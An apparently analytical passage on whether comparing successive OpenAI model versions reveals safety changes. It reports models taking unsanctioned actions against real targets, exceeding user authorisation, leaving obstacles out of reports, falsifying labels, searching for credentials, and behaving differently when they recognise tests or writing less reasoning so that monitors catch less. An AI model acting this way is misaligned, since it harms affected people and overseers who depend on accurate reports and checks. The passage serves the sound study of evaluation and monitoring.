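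A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that OpenAI had patched known failures one by one without fixing what caused them. It argues this partly because less serious misbehaviour was almost as common in Astra as in Sol when OpenAI simulated the models' use on coding tasks. The system card now reports a clear fall, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. But AISI's result still fits the post's explanation, as does the fact that Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol in the same simulation.

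AISI found the problem because it had based its test on real cases, some of which it had seen itself. In 122 runs of an earlier exercise, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These incidents, which mostly involved one company's model, helped AISI find a fault in a different company's model.

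### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work accurately.

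Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in another way, becoming less "lazy", or less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and that OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and unauthorised action. Persistence and unauthorised action are plausibly connected, since a model that keeps trying will meet more obstacles that it ought to respect. If so, a developer who deliberately makes a model more persistent should expect its old record on staying within scope to be a poor guide to the new version's behaviour.

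OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and it was less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted when the model would refuse high-risk requests. OpenAI apparently tested for both of the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1 and still accepted some deterioration in one of them, which required a judgement about how much was acceptable.

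### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a protein, a language model may pick up signs that its situation is artificial and act differently as a result. If one version does this more than another, a comparison between them can be wrong even when every score is accurate.

Suppose that version $i$ recognises a share $r_i$ of the tests, misbehaves at rate $b_i$ when it does not recognise them, and never misbehaves when it does. The measured rate is then

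$$m_i = (1-r_i)\,b_i.$$

Suppose neither version of a model misbehaves when it recognises a test. If the old version recognises 3% of tests and misbehaves in 4% of the others, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 3.9%. If the new version recognises 50% and misbehaves in 8% of the others, its measured rate is 4.0%. Given enough prompts, the two would pass an equivalence test with a margin of half a percentage point, although the new version misbehaves twice as often when it takes a situation to be real.

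Recognition rates of this size are realistic. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined the reasoning Astra writes before it answers. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo found very little misbehaviour in some of its tests. In one, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because Astra recognised tests so often and partly because Apollo had only three days.

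Models seem less likely to recognise tests made from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from staff who used Codex, its coding agent, and had both Astra and Sol produce the next step. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of these tests and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 tasks and by Sol in 73. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had mentioned an evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol.

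That check is reassuring but incomplete, because it removes only the test recognition that a model writes down. thezvi believes that Astra also recognises tests silently. thezvi also expects tests to become more misleading over time, and so takes GPT-6.2 Astra's similar scores as a sign that its behaviour has become worse. OpenAI saw more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model's behaviour outside tests could have become worse, as in the calculation above, but similar scores do not show that it did.

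Recognising a test can also push a result the other way, because a model that thinks nothing is real may attack a target it would otherwise leave alone. AISI considers this the main limitation of its supply-chain result. AISI still cannot dismiss the attacks, because in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly stated that their surroundings were simulated and then acted against real targets. A developer therefore often does not know whether to correct a score up or down.

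### When the instrument reads the new version less well

Developers increasingly use one model to monitor another, and the monitor often relies on the other model's written reasoning. As long as that reasoning remains informative, the monitor can catch misbehaviour that would look innocent from the model's actions alone, such as when the model writes that it will skip a check and hide the fact.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, mostly because Astra writes less and sometimes writes almost nothing. Where Astra reasons at length, much of the difference disappears. Astra is also much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, which makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. In one range of lengths, it followed them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for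 GPT-5.5.

A drug manufacturer's test for leftover cell proteins may miss those that a new process leaves behind. AI developers face a more serious version of this problem, because training can change a model's behaviour and the evidence of that behaviour at the same time. If training makes a model's reasoning shorter, the reasoning may show less misbehaviour even though the model misbehaves as often as before.

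The Codex comparison shows how much this could matter, because OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning. If it caught a share $s_0$ of Sol's serious cases and $s_1$ of Astra's, the real numbers would be $73/s_0$ and $34/s_1$. These are equal when $s_1/s_0 = 34/73$, or about 0.47, so there would be no real improvement only if the monitor were less than half as good at catching Astra's cases. That seems unlikely, but a smaller loss would still shrink the improvement. If the monitor were 70% as good, Astra's real rate would be about a third lower than Sol's, compared with more than half in the raw counts.

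A developer can estimate $s_0$ and $s_1$ the way it would check an AI judge, using cases from each version whose true answers it already knows. When OpenAI did this on a separate set of tasks, monitors that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol, while monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra.

The two problems make each other worse. OpenAI used a model's written reasoning to identify the tasks in which it had recognised a test, and correcting for that recognition becomes less reliable as the model writes less reasoning.

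### Incomplete tests or a faulty method

A defender of equivalence testing could reply that none of these updates passed a proper equivalence test and then caused harm. OpenAI never tested whether the updated GPT-4o was as sycophantic as the previous version, and the update would very probably have failed such a test. With GPT-6.1, comparing versions worked as it should, because OpenAI measured deception and scope, found a deterioration and withheld the model. Updates that go wrong are also more likely to be written up than updates that changed nothing.

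Williams and colleagues found that many kinds of misbehaviour barely changed in frequency from one OpenAI release to the next. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also all scored between 95.5 and 95.6 on HealthBench Consensus, a test of answers to health questions. But their scores on a harder version for clinicians rose from 51.8 to 60.5 and then 64.7. Two models can match on a test because both are close to the maximum score.

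Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a starker example from AISI's trial on a simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt to break in, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so an attacker with a fixed budget could attempt about two and a half times as many break-ins with the newer model. These figures do not predict success against a real company, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and the network had no human defenders. They do show that the two Astra models differed in a way that affects risk, despite their equal success rates.

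The GPT-4o update therefore counts against OpenAI's choice of tests more than against equivalence testing. The company could have put sycophancy on its list beforehand, because its own rules already included it. This defence of equivalence testing is weaker for a failure that nobody has seen before, such as the calculator hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. If an incomplete list can always be blamed, no failure could count against the method. AISI accepts that tests built from past incidents are valuable, but calls detecting new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

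Adding more tests does not help when a model recognises tests or its reasoning is no longer readable, so both problems are objections to the method itself. If a new version recognises half of a developer's tests, adding twenty more of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. The developer needs evidence that does not share this weakness, such as a comparison during real use or a check of what the model's actions did to files and accounts. Comparisons during real use can still mislead, because users can prefer the version that is worse for them, as the GPT-4o update showed.
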